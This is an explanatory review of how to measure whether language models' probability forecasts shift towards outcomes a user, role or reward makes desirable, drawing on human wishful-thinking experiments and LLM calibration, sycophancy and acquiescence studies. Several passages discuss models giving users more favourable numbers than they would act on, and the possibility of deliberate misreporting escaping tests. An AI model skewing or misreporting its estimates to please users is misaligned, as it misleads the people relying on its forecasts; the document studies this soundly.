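# Desirability effects on language models' probability estimates and forecasts

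## What would it mean for a language model's forecast to be biased by what is desirable?

People use large language models to estimate how likely things are, such as whether a candidate will win or a treatment will work. A *desirability effect* is a change in such an estimate caused by making the outcome desirable while the evidence stays the same. Psychologists have looked for the same effect in people since at least the 1950s, under names such as wishful thinking and desirability bias.

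Suppose a company plans to launch a product. An analyst gives a model a file containing the pre-orders, two lukewarm reviews and the sales records of some similar products. The analyst tells the model to advise the founder and asks for the probability that the product meets its first-year sales target. The model answers 70%. In a fresh conversation, the analyst provides the same file and asks the same question, but tells the model to advise a rival company. This time it answers 60%. Unless the gap is noise, something about whom the model was advising changed its estimate.

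The size of the effect, *v*, is half the gap between the forecasts in the "desired" and "undesired" versions. Here *v* is (70 − 60) / 2 = 5 points, so the wish raises the forecast 5 points above the midpoint of 65 in one conversation and lowers it 5 points below the midpoint in the other.

### Getting a probability out of a model

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. Researchers sometimes use a coarser scale. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) had models answer a forecasting question yes or no and rate the likelihood from 1 to 10, then rescaled the rating to run from 0 to 1. Stated numbers tend to cluster around certain values. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100% and in multiples of 5. A desirability effect of two percentage points could disappear in that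 rounding or appear as a jump of five.

A model's stated probabilities cluster on a few values, but the probabilities it assigns to each digit can give a finer estimate. Before a model writes each piece of text (a *token*), it assigns a probability to every possible token. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses these probabilities to average over the possible tens and units digits. If a model writes 70 but gave a 40% chance to starting with a 6, the average is 66, so two prompts that both produce "70" can have different averages.

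A forecast can also be read directly from token probabilities, using the probability the model assigns to the word "yes" or to the words of its answer. These probabilities depend on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of factual questions, the average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In the launch example, "advise the founder" and "advise the rival" are different texts, so some of the difference in token probabilities between them may have nothing to do with anyone's wishes.

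The remaining option is repeated sampling. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If a model gives the launch a 70% chance but answers with its best guess every time, it will answer "yes" all 50 times, and this method will put its confidence at 100%. Sampling the stated percentage several times and averaging avoids this.

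### Scoring the number

A forecaster has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability should happen. Checking this requires a set of *resolved questions*, whose outcomes are known. The same questions can be used to calculate a *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses the Brier score to grade models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

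If the product meets its target, the founder's adviser, who said 70%, scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and the rival's adviser, who said 60%, scores 0.16. If it misses, they score 0.49 and 0.36. Suppose that products with files like this one succeed 65% of the time. Over many launches, the founder's adviser averages 0.65 × 0.09 + 0.35 × 0.49 = 0.23, and the rival's adviser averages 0.65 × 0.16 + 0.35 × 0.36 = 0.23. An adviser who always said 65% would average 0.2275, which is only slightly better. A model can therefore have a very good Brier score even if its forecasts are biased towards what its user wants. A calibration chart would show the errors, but tracing them to desirability would require sorting the questions by which outcome each user wanted.

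Researchers can use *complementary pairs* to check a model's forecasts without knowing the outcome. They ask in one conversation whether a product will meet its target and in another whether it will miss, and coherent answers sum to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a bet to illustrate why incoherence matters. If a forecaster gives each of the two main American parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%, which leaves 15 points unaccounted for. A sum other than 100% proves that the pair is incoherent but not that desirability biased the answers, since a general habit of agreeing (*acquiescence*) or disagreeing with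 any statement would also break the sum.

### Base models and chat models

To build an assistant, developers first train a *base model* to continue ordinary text. *Post-training* then turns it into a *chat model* that answers requests, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Post-training is a plausible source of desirability effects because people may prefer good news.

The findings so far concern calibration, which is different from desirability bias. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics questions when they answered directly, while many chat models were overconfident. They attribute this to how the models are trained. Training penalises a base model for every badly predicted word, so if it is 70% confident on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, it can lower its penalty by moving probability away from its top answer,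 and training tends to find that improvement. Rewarding preferred answers does not push the model to make this correction. In one model family, the base version and a version further trained only on example dialogues were much better calibrated than the version that was also trained on preferences. *BaseCal* (2026) found the same gap between base and post-trained models in all three families it examined.

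The chat format may contribute to chat models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier work tested chat models only in that format, so the effect of the format could not be separated from the effect of training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. This evidence concerns whether answers to factual questions are right, and does not show that chat models rate desirable events as more likely.

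### What has to stay fixed

Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, define desirability bias as a causal influence of preferences on expectations, and they insist on experiments that vary the preference because a correlation could have another explanation. Voters tend to expect their own candidate to win, for example, but whatever makes them like the candidate may also make a win look probable. A language model can also give desirable outcomes high probabilities without being biased, because many of them, such as a plane landing safely, are in fact likely.

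The two prompts must therefore share the same event, evidence and way of asking, and differ only in how desirable the outcome is. Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, come close to this. For example, they told models that the chance of drawing a blue ball was 50%, based on 100 simulation trials, and then varied how good or bad a blue ball would be for the character the model was playing. The stated 50% serves as a baseline, and a neutral version of the prompt can show whether a desirable outcome raised the estimate or an undesirable one lowered it, which *v* alone cannot.

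An outcome can be desirable in several ways, and the launch question can be made to carry each of them:

| What makes the outcome desirable | "Desired" version | "Undesired" version |
|---|---|---|
| It is good for the model or its character | The model plays a manager who keeps her job if the product sells | The model plays a manager who loses his job if it sells |
| It is good for the user | The user has invested in the product | The user has bet against it |
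| It is good for an assigned side | The prompt tells the model to argue that the product will sell | The prompt tells it to argue the opposite |
| The prompt attaches a reward | The model earns points if the product sells | The model earns points if it does not |
| It is good in general, with no party named | "Will the product succeed?" | "Will the product fail?" |

Benefit to the model itself is one of the harder kinds of desirability to test cleanly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) has the model estimate how likely a situation is for an abstract subject and then for itself. But a program and a person don't have the same chance of falling ill, for example, so the comparison changes the event as well as who stands to benefit. Giving the model a character to play avoids this problem.

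Favouring outcomes that benefit the user is similar to *sycophancy*, the tendency to shift an answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear. The user's beliefs and wishes can conflict, as when a founder wants her product to succeed but expects it to fail. A model that shifts towards her expectation will then lower its estimate of success, while one that shifts towards her wish will raise it. Similarly, points awarded if the product sells make that outcome desirable, while points awarded for an accurate forecast should not change an honest estimate. Decision theorists use the term prize independence for the requirement that a belief about an event stay the same when only the payoffs change.

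In the last row of the table, no one gains or loses, and only the *valence* varies, meaning whether the outcome is described as good or bad. Cho and Koshiyama use 60 third-person scenarios of this type, such as whether someone passes an exam. The two versions ask about opposite outcomes, so this design relies entirely on complementary pairs and has the same problem with acquiescence.

### Overconfidence without a wish

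*Overconfidence* is stated confidence higher than the rate of being right or of winning. It does not require desire: a forecaster who gives a 90% chance to earthquakes that happen 70% of the time is overconfident but presumably does not want earthquakes. Krizan and Windschitl list other causes of optimistic forecasts that do not involve desire, such as bad information about a disease and a tendency to use the upper part of any probability scale.

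Debates between models show how easily overconfidence can be confused with desirability bias. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debating each other put their own chance of winning at 73% on average after the opening speeches and 83% after the closing ones. Two opponents cannot both have an 83% chance of winning, so the models were overconfident, but this doesn't show whether being assigned a side made winning desirable to them. Each debater had also just written arguments for its own position, and reading those could raise its estimate even if it had no stake in the result. Separating these explanations would require showing a model the same finished debate twice and changing only which side it is assigned.

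### When a preference should move the forecast

A person who wants an outcome can sometimes help bring it about. Krizan and Windschitl give the example of a runner who wants to win, trains harder as a result, and so has a better chance. They restrict their review to outcomes that the judge cannot control. In the launch example, the founder can cut the price or buy advertising, so a model that is told it is helping her may reasonably raise its estimate a little. Asking about a regulator's decision instead, or telling both advisers exactly what the founder will do, removes this reason for a higher estimate.

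A wish or an opinion may also be evidence. Suppose the file supports a 60% chance that a product will sell, and high hopes are twice as common among founders whose products sell as among founders whose products flop. Learning that this founder has high hopes changes the odds from 60:40 to 120:40, so an unbiased forecast would rise 15 points, to 75%.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) handle this with an extra condition. They ask for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with an unnamed third party predicting the outcome, then with the user predicting it. They treat the shift in the third-party version as a response to the opinion's value as information, and count any further shift in the user version as sycophancy. This control is good but imperfect. A founder may well know more about her product than a stranger does, in which case part of the further shift is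 legitimate. Atwell and colleagues also expect that quoting only one outside opinion hints at what the user thinks, so the third-party version may itself produce some sycophancy, which the comparison would miss.

### Estimate, report or portrayal

Suppose the analyst has dealt with all of this and still gets 70% for the founder and 60% for the rival. The model's *estimate* may have moved, in which case anything else it works out from that estimate, such as how much stock to order, would move too. Or only the *report* may have moved, so that the founder got a more favorable number than the one the model would act on. Or the model may be giving a *portrayal* of a hopeful person, as a novelist does when writing a hopeful character's lines.

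Yongsatianchot and Marsella found the clearest sign of portrayal. In one condition, they told models that their character felt "really hopeful" about a draw from an urn. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 3, all available by early 2025, gave probabilities above the stated 50% even when the draw had no consequences for the character. Because the character had no reason to want either outcome, the instruction to be hopeful is a more likely cause than desire.

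Researchers can separate a model's estimate from its report by comparing what the model states with what it does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability captured all the information the model was using, knowing the decision would not improve a prediction of the patient's true condition based on that probability. The decision did improve the prediction in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

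The launch forecasts could be tested the same way, by offering both advisers an identical bet on the sales target and checking whether their choices differ as much as their percentages. Yamin and colleagues concede that such tests would not catch deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated model. Atwell and colleagues treat stated probabilities as "behavioral commitments" and make no claim about what underlies them. Most experiments on desirability ask only for a number, so they rarely show whether the model's estimate has changed or the model is portraying a role. A founder who orders stock because of the 70% forecast is misled either way. The difference matters to whoever has to fix the model, because removing the role from the prompt should stop a portrayal but might not correct an estimate that has really changed.

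## What did experiments on people find about wishful thinking?

People often expect what they want. Krizan and Windschitl cite the 1932 American presidential election, in which 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Such a correlation can have causes other than desire, so psychologists ran experiments in which they controlled which outcome people wanted, usually by attaching money or points to one outcome.

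### Marked cards

The best-known experiments use packs of cards. Marks ran one with children in 1951, and Irwin repeated it with university students in 1953. The experimenter tells the participant what share of a pack's cards are marked, from 10% to 90%, and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose a point. Before the draw, the participant says whether she expects a marked card. Each share is used both when a marked card wins a point and when it loses one, so the two cases differ only in whether she wants to draw a marked card.

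Across all the packs, 61% of Irwin's students expected a marked card when it would win them a point, and 48% when it would lose them one. Reviewers often express such a gap as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. The odds of expecting a marked card were 61:39 (1.56) when it won a point and 48:52 (0.92) when it lost one, so the ratio is about 1.7. The children were far more hopeful. When only 10% of the cards would count, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it won a point, and none did if it lost a point.

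The psychologist Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that participants had no reason to separate what they expected from what they wished. Later experimenters told people to be accurate or paid them for correct predictions, and still found the desirability effect. It also appeared when the experimenter picked the card, so an illusion of control over the draw probably does not explain it.

Krizan and Windschitl found 17 reports of experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was, and pooled the results by task and by type of answer:

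| Task | What participants gave | Pooled effect | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | A prediction of the outcome | Odds ratio 2.26 | 841 |
| Games of chance | A probability or confidence rating | g = 0.01 | 286 |
| Contests and other realistic events | A probability | g = 0.20 | 409 |

Here *g* is the gap between the average answers for desired and undesired outcomes, divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, and an odds ratio of 2.5 is medium. So people predicted a card considerably more often when they wanted it, but on average, wanting an outcome did not change the probabilities they stated for games of chance. Paying for accuracy made little difference to the predictions. The odds ratio was 2.09 in experiments that encouraged accuracy and 2.31 in those that did not.

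The small effect for realistic events comes from only five samples, whose results conflict. In two experiments, people rated their own team's chances in a dart contest 3 to 10 points higher than their opponents rated them. In a trivia contest, people were too optimistic about their teammate on easy categories and too pessimistic on hard ones, so there was no overall effect. A few experimenters asked for bets instead of estimates, and people bet more on the outcomes they wanted, at least when the odds were even. Krizan and Windschitl are cautious about this evidence because people may simply dislike betting against themselves.

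### Why predictions move more than probabilities

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, proposed an explanation they call *biased guessing*. Someone may know that a card drawn from a pack of four marked and six unmarked cards has a 40% chance of being marked. But if she has to predict one outcome, she can't be sure of being right, and if she treats her answer as a guess, she will tend to guess the outcome she wants. If she is asked for the chance instead, she can just say 40%.

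Two rival explanations predict different results. If desire made four marked cards out of ten seem like more, people should also state a higher chance of drawing one. If desire made people need less evidence to predict an outcome, it should also affect their answers to questions of fact.

Windschitl and colleagues first repeated the card experiment, but had a computer tell participants what each card was worth so that the experimenter couldn't give hints, a precaution earlier researchers had skipped. Participants predicted the critical card 69% of the time when it would earn them a dollar, 50% when it was worth nothing and 38% when it would cost them a dollar. The researchers then used trivia questions instead of cards, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. A participant might gain a dollar if the answer was the whale, regardless of her prediction, plus 25 cents for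 answering correctly. Participants predicted the desired answer 58% of the time and the undesired one 52%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Desirability had a larger effect on questions that almost nobody could answer, such as which of two unfamiliar men invented the lava lamp. On those, participants predicted the desired answer 48% of the time and the undesired one 31%.

The fourth experiment compared the two kinds of answer directly. Some students predicted which card the experimenter had drawn, and others marked its likelihood on a sliding scale:

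| Value of the critical card | Share predicting it | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of $1 | 72.3% | 52.8% |
| Nothing | 48.2% | 50.2% |
| Loss of $1 | 37.7% | 47.8% |

For the likelihoods, *v* is 2.5 points, while half the gap in the predictions is about 17 points. The likelihood effect narrowly missed statistical significance with about two dozen people in the group, so a small bias in stated probabilities remains possible. In a final experiment, each participant gave both a "statistical assessment" and a "hunch" on separate sliding scales, and only the hunches leaned towards the desired card.

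In all the card experiments, participants could copy the probability from the description of the pack. Park, Windschitl and colleagues gave participants no probability to copy in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*. They assigned 269 students to one of two basketball teams, promised them a candy bar if their team won, and showed them footage of a real game. The video stopped with ten seconds left and one team ahead by a point. When asked which team would win, 75.4% of the students named their own. The effect disappeared when the question was which team was more likely to win, with 48.9% naming their own.

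It persisted in a second contest, an obstacle race in which one of two athletes held a steady lead. When participants predicted the winner, 82.4% chose the athlete assigned to them. When they judged who was more likely to win, 67.6% favored their assigned athlete if they had two options, and 64.7% did if they had a six-point scale. The difference between the questions came entirely from people assigned to the trailing athlete, since for the others, the athlete they wanted to win was already ahead. Among those assigned to the trailing athlete, 82% predicted that he would win, but only 44% called him the more likely winner when given two options.

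The biased-guessing account had to change because the gap appeared here even when both questions offered two options. Windschitl and colleagues had thought that the gap arose because a sliding scale leaves no room for a guess. Park and colleagues instead suggest that people take a request for a prediction as an invitation to give a hunch. They cite a study in which many petroleum experts predicted that a well would succeed even though they had put its chance of success below 30%.

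The balance of evidence also affects the size of the bias in realistic contests. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues had people predict races between toy cars and found a larger bias when the two cars looked equally fast. Adding bumps and obstacles made the races more random but did not reliably increase the bias.

### Farmers and bakers

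Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict the price at a later date, which would be between £4,000 and £16,000. He assigned half of them to be farmers, who would earn more if the price was high, and half to be bakers, who would earn more if it was low. Everyone saw the same charts and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Their earnings as farmers or bakers depended on the actual price, not on their predictions.

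The farmers' predictions were £452 higher on average. Half of that gap is £226, or about 2% of the £12,000 range. The true gap in beliefs may be larger, since a cautious farmer has a reason to predict a low price so that she collects the accuracy bonus if her wheat sells badly. The £452 figure excludes 13 students who admitted to shading their predictions. Including them reduces the gap to £390.

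Mayraz also varied the maximum bonus for accuracy. The gap was £298 with a £1 maximum, roughly £560 with £2 and £645 with £5. The increase could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that paying people more made them less biased.

This result is evidence against one explanation of wishful thinking, a theory by Brunnermeier and Parker in which people choose how optimistic to be by weighing the pleasure of anticipation against the harm of being wrong. For this experiment, the theory predicts a bias proportional to κσ²/α, where κ is the participant's gain per pound of price change, σ² is her uncertainty and α is the size of the accuracy bonus. A bonus five times as large should therefore shrink the bias to a fifth, but the data are inconsistent with that pattern.

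In Mayraz's theory, people do not choose their bias. If a person would give an outcome *s* the probability *p(s)* when she had no stake in it, having a stake leads her to give it a probability proportional to *p(s)* × *e*^(ψ*f(s)*), where *f(s)* is what she gains from the outcome and ψ is her degree of optimism. Suppose that two outcomes are equally likely, and that one pays enough to make ψ*f* equal to 0.2 while the other pays nothing. Her odds for the paying outcome rise from 1 to *e*^0.2, or 1.22, and her probability for it rises from 50% to 55%. The formula does not include the accuracy bonus, so the theory predicts the same bias whatever the bonus is. However, the largest bonus in the experiment was only £5, so the results give weak grounds for predicting what people do when errors are very expensive.

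Both theories predict more bias under more uncertainty, and Mayraz found it. The gap was £635 on the charts that students felt least sure about and £269 on the rest. But he also found a larger gap among students who thought that market prices were predictable (£613) than among those who didn't (£292). That difference is uncertain, but one would expect the opposite if the farmers and bakers were picking a pleasant number because any guess seemed as good as another. Biased guessing explains the card experiments better than it explains this one.

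### Good news about other people

Farmers and bakers had money at stake, but *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2022) tested whether people also lean towards news that is merely pleasant. Thaler asked over 1,500 Americans questions such as what share of children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years. Participants gave a guess that they considered equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from one of two equally likely sources, one always right and one always wrong, and participants rated the chance that it came from the source that was always right.

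Since each person thought that "higher" and "lower" were equally likely to be true, neither message should have changed their view of the source. Rating good news as more likely to be true would therefore be a bias, but Thaler found no sign of one. People rated good news 0.2 points *less* likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7 points, which rules out all but a very small bias in favour of good news. The same method did detect bias on other topics. Participants rated news that suited their political party 5.3 points more likely to be true, and news that they had done better than expected on the experiment's questions 8.5 points more likely.

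Thaler surveyed other people, and a sizeable majority expected good news about strangers' survival to make people happier. This is evidence against the explanation that the participants did not care about strangers' survival. He concludes that happiness alone is not enough to make people distort evidence, and that they do so when it touches their identity, self-image or something they want to persuade others of.

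Mayraz's farmers had none of those motives, only a payment. Other experiments with payments have given mixed results. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) reviews this work and cites one experimenter who found no overall bias towards outcomes that paid more, and a team that found wishful thinking about losses but not about gains. Qiao's own experiment suggests that the results disagree partly because people differ in how they handle evidence that has two explanations.

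In that experiment, a computer picks one of two carts at random, then draws a ball from urn X or urn Y in that cart. The participant sees only the ball's colour and gives the probability that it came from an urn marked X. Suppose that the urns contain these shares of purple balls, that X and Y are equally likely, and that the ball is purple:

| | Urn X | Urn Y | Chance of X if this is the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
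| Cart A | 80% | 35% | 70% |
| Cart B | 40% | 80% | 33% |

One person considers both carts, as probability theory requires, and answers 51%. Another uses only the cart that best fits the evidence. She chooses B, where purple is slightly more common overall, and answers 33%. If urn X pays more, and wanting X makes both people treat purple balls as slightly over an eighth more common in X than they are, the first person's answer rises by about 3 points. The second person now thinks cart A fits better, so her answer rises to 72%.

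Qiao sorted participants into types by their answers in rounds with equal payoffs, then compared those answers with the ones they gave when X paid more. The higher payoff raised the stated probability of X by only 1.7 points on average, but a minority showed a much larger bias. The increase was 8.4 points among the roughly 17% of participants who picked the best-fitting cart, and 0.5 points among the more than 60% who averaged across the carts. The size of the best-fit group depends on the statistical method, and was about a third of participants in another version of the analysis.

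### Your risk and other people's

Other research compares people's forecasts for themselves with their forecasts for others. In 1980, Weinstein asked students how their own chances of various events, such as having a heart attack or owning a home, compared with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Psychologists call this *unrealistic optimism* because the members of a group can't, on average, be luckier than the group itself.

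But most people can have a below-average risk. In 2011, Harris and Hahn showed that unbiased people could produce Weinstein's pattern. Suppose that in a group of 100, 10 people have a 55% risk of a disease and the other 90 have a 5% risk, so the average is 10%. Everyone knows these numbers and compares their own risk with the average on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The 90 correctly answer −1. The 10 correctly answer +3, the highest rating, which can't show how far above average they are. The group's mean is (−90 + 30) / 100 = −0.6, which looks like optimism although nobody has made a mistake.

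Krizan and Windschitl left such comparisons out of their review for a related reason. People asked to compare themselves with others may think mainly about their own strengths and overlook other people's, which would make them optimistic even if their wishes had no effect.

In 2011, Sharot and colleagues published a test of whether optimism affects how people learn from new information. Participants estimated their own risk of a misfortune, learned how common it was among people like them, and later estimated their own risk again. The researchers counted an average risk below the first estimate as good news and one above it as bad news. People moved their estimates further towards the average when it was good news than when it was bad.

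Shah, Harris and colleagues argued in 2016 that this pattern, too, can arise without bias. The true average may be good news for someone even if it is above her own risk, because she may have believed that the average was higher still. Consider four people who learn that the average risk is 30%. Two think of themselves as typical, and two know something, such as a healthy family history, that halves their odds. All four update exactly as probability theory requires:

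| Person | Average she had believed | Own risk before | Own risk after | Counted as | Movement towards the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 40% | 40% | 30% | Good news | 10 points |
| Typical | 20% | 20% | 30% | Bad news | 10 points |
| Low risk | 40% | 25% | 17.6% | Bad news | −7.4 points |
| Low risk | 20% | 11.1% | 17.6% | Bad news | 6.5 points |

The average movement is 10 points after good news and about 3 points after bad news, even though nobody is biased. The third person causes most of the difference, because the task counts her reasonable relief as a failure to learn from bad news. The effect would roughly cancel out if the sample had as many high-risk people as low-risk people. But when a few people carry most of the risk, a sample will usually contain many more people below the average than above it.

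Shah and colleagues found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments that they analysed in several ways, though they conceded that every available method had weaknesses. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that those experiments were also flawed. In their reanalysis, people still updated more optimistically than probability theory allows, including for positive events. The two sides have not agreed on a test. The card and price experiments avoid this dispute because the experimenter randomly assigns which outcome each person wants, so any differences in real risk or knowledge average out.

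### Plaintiffs and defendants

In experiments from the 1990s by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of participants read the file of a lawsuit and tried to agree on a settlement. One was randomly assigned to play the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each also predicted what a judge would award and was rewarded for accuracy. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did, and the disagreement led some pairs to miss settlements that would have saved both sides money. Random assignment does not, however, establish how a wish affects a forecast.

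Mayraz notes that this could happen without wishful thinking. People preparing to bargain may read the file for arguments that help their side, then base their forecast on what they remember. In a later experiment, Babcock and colleagues told some participants which side they were on only after they had read the file. The gap between the two sides' predictions was much smaller, and far fewer pairs failed to settle. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from how people read evidence once they have a side. That reading could still be motivated, since a plaintiff may find her own arguments more convincing because she wants to win, but this differs from raising her estimate after she has weighed the evidence.

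### Designing a fair test for a model

Researchers can give a language model almost the same task as the farmers and bakers, plus a neutral version. The evidence should require interpretation, as a chart or a file would, and should not strongly favour either outcome. If the model is told that five of the ten cards are marked, it can simply answer 50%, even if desirability would bias its estimate on a harder question.

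"Who will win?", "Who is more likely to win?" and "What is the probability that she wins?" should be asked in separate conversations, because people answered the first two differently and a model trained on human writing might do the same. A bias in the winners a model picks would not show that its probability estimates are biased.

A prompt can give the model its role before or after the case file, as in the lawsuit experiment. Most language models process text from beginning to end, so a role that appears after the file can't affect how the model processes the file, though it can affect which parts the model uses in its answer. Testing both orders would show how much of a shift depends on the model having a role before it reads the evidence. The payoff for the outcome also has to stay separate from any reward for accuracy, as it did for Mayraz's students.

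Finally, the test has to be large enough to detect a small effect. In the experiments by Windschitl and by Qiao, the average shifts were about 2 points when people gave probabilities for games of chance, which means a gap of about 4 points between the desired and undesired versions. If a model's answers to one prompt typically vary by 10 points, 20 runs of each version would leave a standard error of about 3 points on that gap, too much to detect it reliably. With 200 runs of each, the standard error falls to 1 point. The test also needs many scenarios, because repeated runs of one can't show whether the effect holds for others. Results should be reported separately for each model, since an average across models could hide a strong bias in one.

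## How can a desirability effect be told apart from a habit of agreeing?

Suppose a model advising the founder puts the chance that her product meets its sales target at 53%, although the file supports only 40%. The model may have raised its estimate because she wants that outcome, or because it tends to agree with whatever a question proposes (acquiescence). Both habits raise the estimate when the question names the outcome she hopes for.

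An additive model separates desirability from acquiescence. Let *P* be the percentage that the language model would give a statement without either effect. Acquiescence adds *a* points to the percentage for any statement. Desirability adds *v* points if the stated outcome is desired and subtracts *v* if it is undesired. For the launch, suppose *P* = 40, *a* = 5 and *v* = 8. The opposite statement, that the product misses its target, then starts from 60, and its outcome is undesired for someone who wants the product to sell.

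| | "Will it meet its target?" | "Will it miss its target?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising the founder, who wants it to sell | 40 + 5 + 8 = 53 | 60 + 5 − 8 = 57 | 110 |
| Advising the rival, who wants it to flop | 40 + 5 − 8 = 37 | 60 + 5 + 8 = 73 | 110 |

The two answers in each row are a complementary pair, and *v* raises one by as much as it lowers the other, so they sum to 100 + 2*a* whatever *v* is. The two answers in each column contain the same *a*, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Half the difference is therefore *v*, and both (53 − 37)/2 and (73 − 57)/2 equal 8.

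Complementary pairs alone therefore measure acquiescence but not desirability. Cho and Koshiyama's optimism score is the amount by which the answers to paired questions about success and failure sum to more than 100. In this model, the score equals 2*a* and doesn't depend on *v*. A language model whose pairs all sum to exactly 100 could still have a large desirability effect.

Wording and desirability have to vary separately, because changing both together is worse than changing only one. Suppose a researcher asks the founder's adviser whether the product will meet its target (53%) and the rival's adviser whether it will miss (73%, which implies a 27% chance of meeting it). Half the gap between 53 and 27 is 13, which is the desirability effect plus the agreement effect (*v* + *a*). If she swaps the questions, the answer from the founder's adviser implies a 43% chance of meeting the target,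 and the rival's adviser says 37%. Half that gap is 3, or *v* − *a*. With no desirability effect, the same two designs would give 5 and −5.

### Where the additive model fails

Four answers and three unknowns leave one prediction to check, which is that both rows have the same sum. Several things can break it.

One problem is that answers can't go above 100%. If *P* is 95, the founder's adviser would answer 108% to the first question without this limit, but answers 100% instead. The rival's adviser answers 92%, so half the gap is 4 points instead of 8. The answers to the second question are 2% and 18%, so half the gap there is still 8 points. The rows now sum to 102 and 110.

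A wish may also shift forecasts less near the ends of the scale, even when none reach 0% or 100%. If it multiplies the odds, as in Mayraz's theory, a wish that moves a forecast from 50% to 58% moves one of 95% only to about 96%. Researchers can allow for this by measuring shifts in *log-odds*, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*, because multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount to the log-odds.

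Paleka and colleagues make a similar allowance when they score inconsistent pairs. If a forecaster gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its negation, their score is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against both:

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110%, and forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%. Both totals are ten points away from 100%, but the first pair scores 0.010 and the second scores 0.057, more than five times as much.

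The effect of the wish could also depend on the wording. Suppose the wish moves the answer by 8 points when the question is about meeting the target, but by only 2 when it is about missing it. The founder's adviser then answers 53% to the first question and 63% to the second, and the rival's adviser answers 37% and 67%. The rows sum to 116 and 104, and the difference between these sums reveals the interaction.

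Different descriptions of a model's behaviour can fit the same four answers, but the choice between them doesn't matter here. A model that adds 10 points to welcome statements and nothing to unwelcome ones gives the same four answers as a model with *a* = 5 and *v* = 5. Under both descriptions, the desirability effect is 5 points, which is how far the forecast moves from the midpoint when the outcome is made desirable.

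### Do models lean towards "yes"?

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) found an early sign of acquiescence in real forecasts. Between October 2023 and January 2024, the researchers put 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament to twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, asking each model each question three times. The 1,007 forecasts they collected had a mean of 57% and a median of 60%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. The researchers suggest that this may be a machine version of the human tendency to favour the positive answer.

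But Schoenegger and colleagues did not ask the negated questions, so their data can't separate *a* from an ordinary mistake about *P* for these particular events. Luck could also account for much of the gap. If each event independently had a 57% chance of happening, 14 or fewer would happen about 12% of the time. Collecting a thousand forecasts doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because they all concern the same 31 events.

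A more direct test keeps the content of a question and changes its wording. Tjuatja and colleagues reworded 176 survey questions in 2024 and found no consistent tendency to agree in models of the Llama 2 generation. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objects that they had added phrases such as "wouldn't you agree" to the questions, and that a "yes" to a negative question is ambiguous.

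Braun gave five models nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven of them in English. For each text, a model chose between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". In separate conversations, it answered a plain question, such as "Is this clause valid?", and versions that began "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" and "Do you disagree". Braun cites an estimate that people in surveys agree too readily by around 10%. In English, the models appeared to do the opposite. GPT-4o chose the first label for 63% of the texts but said yes to the plain question for only 37%. Braun concludes that models are biased towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement, except that Llama 3.3 70B rarely said no when asked whether it disagreed.

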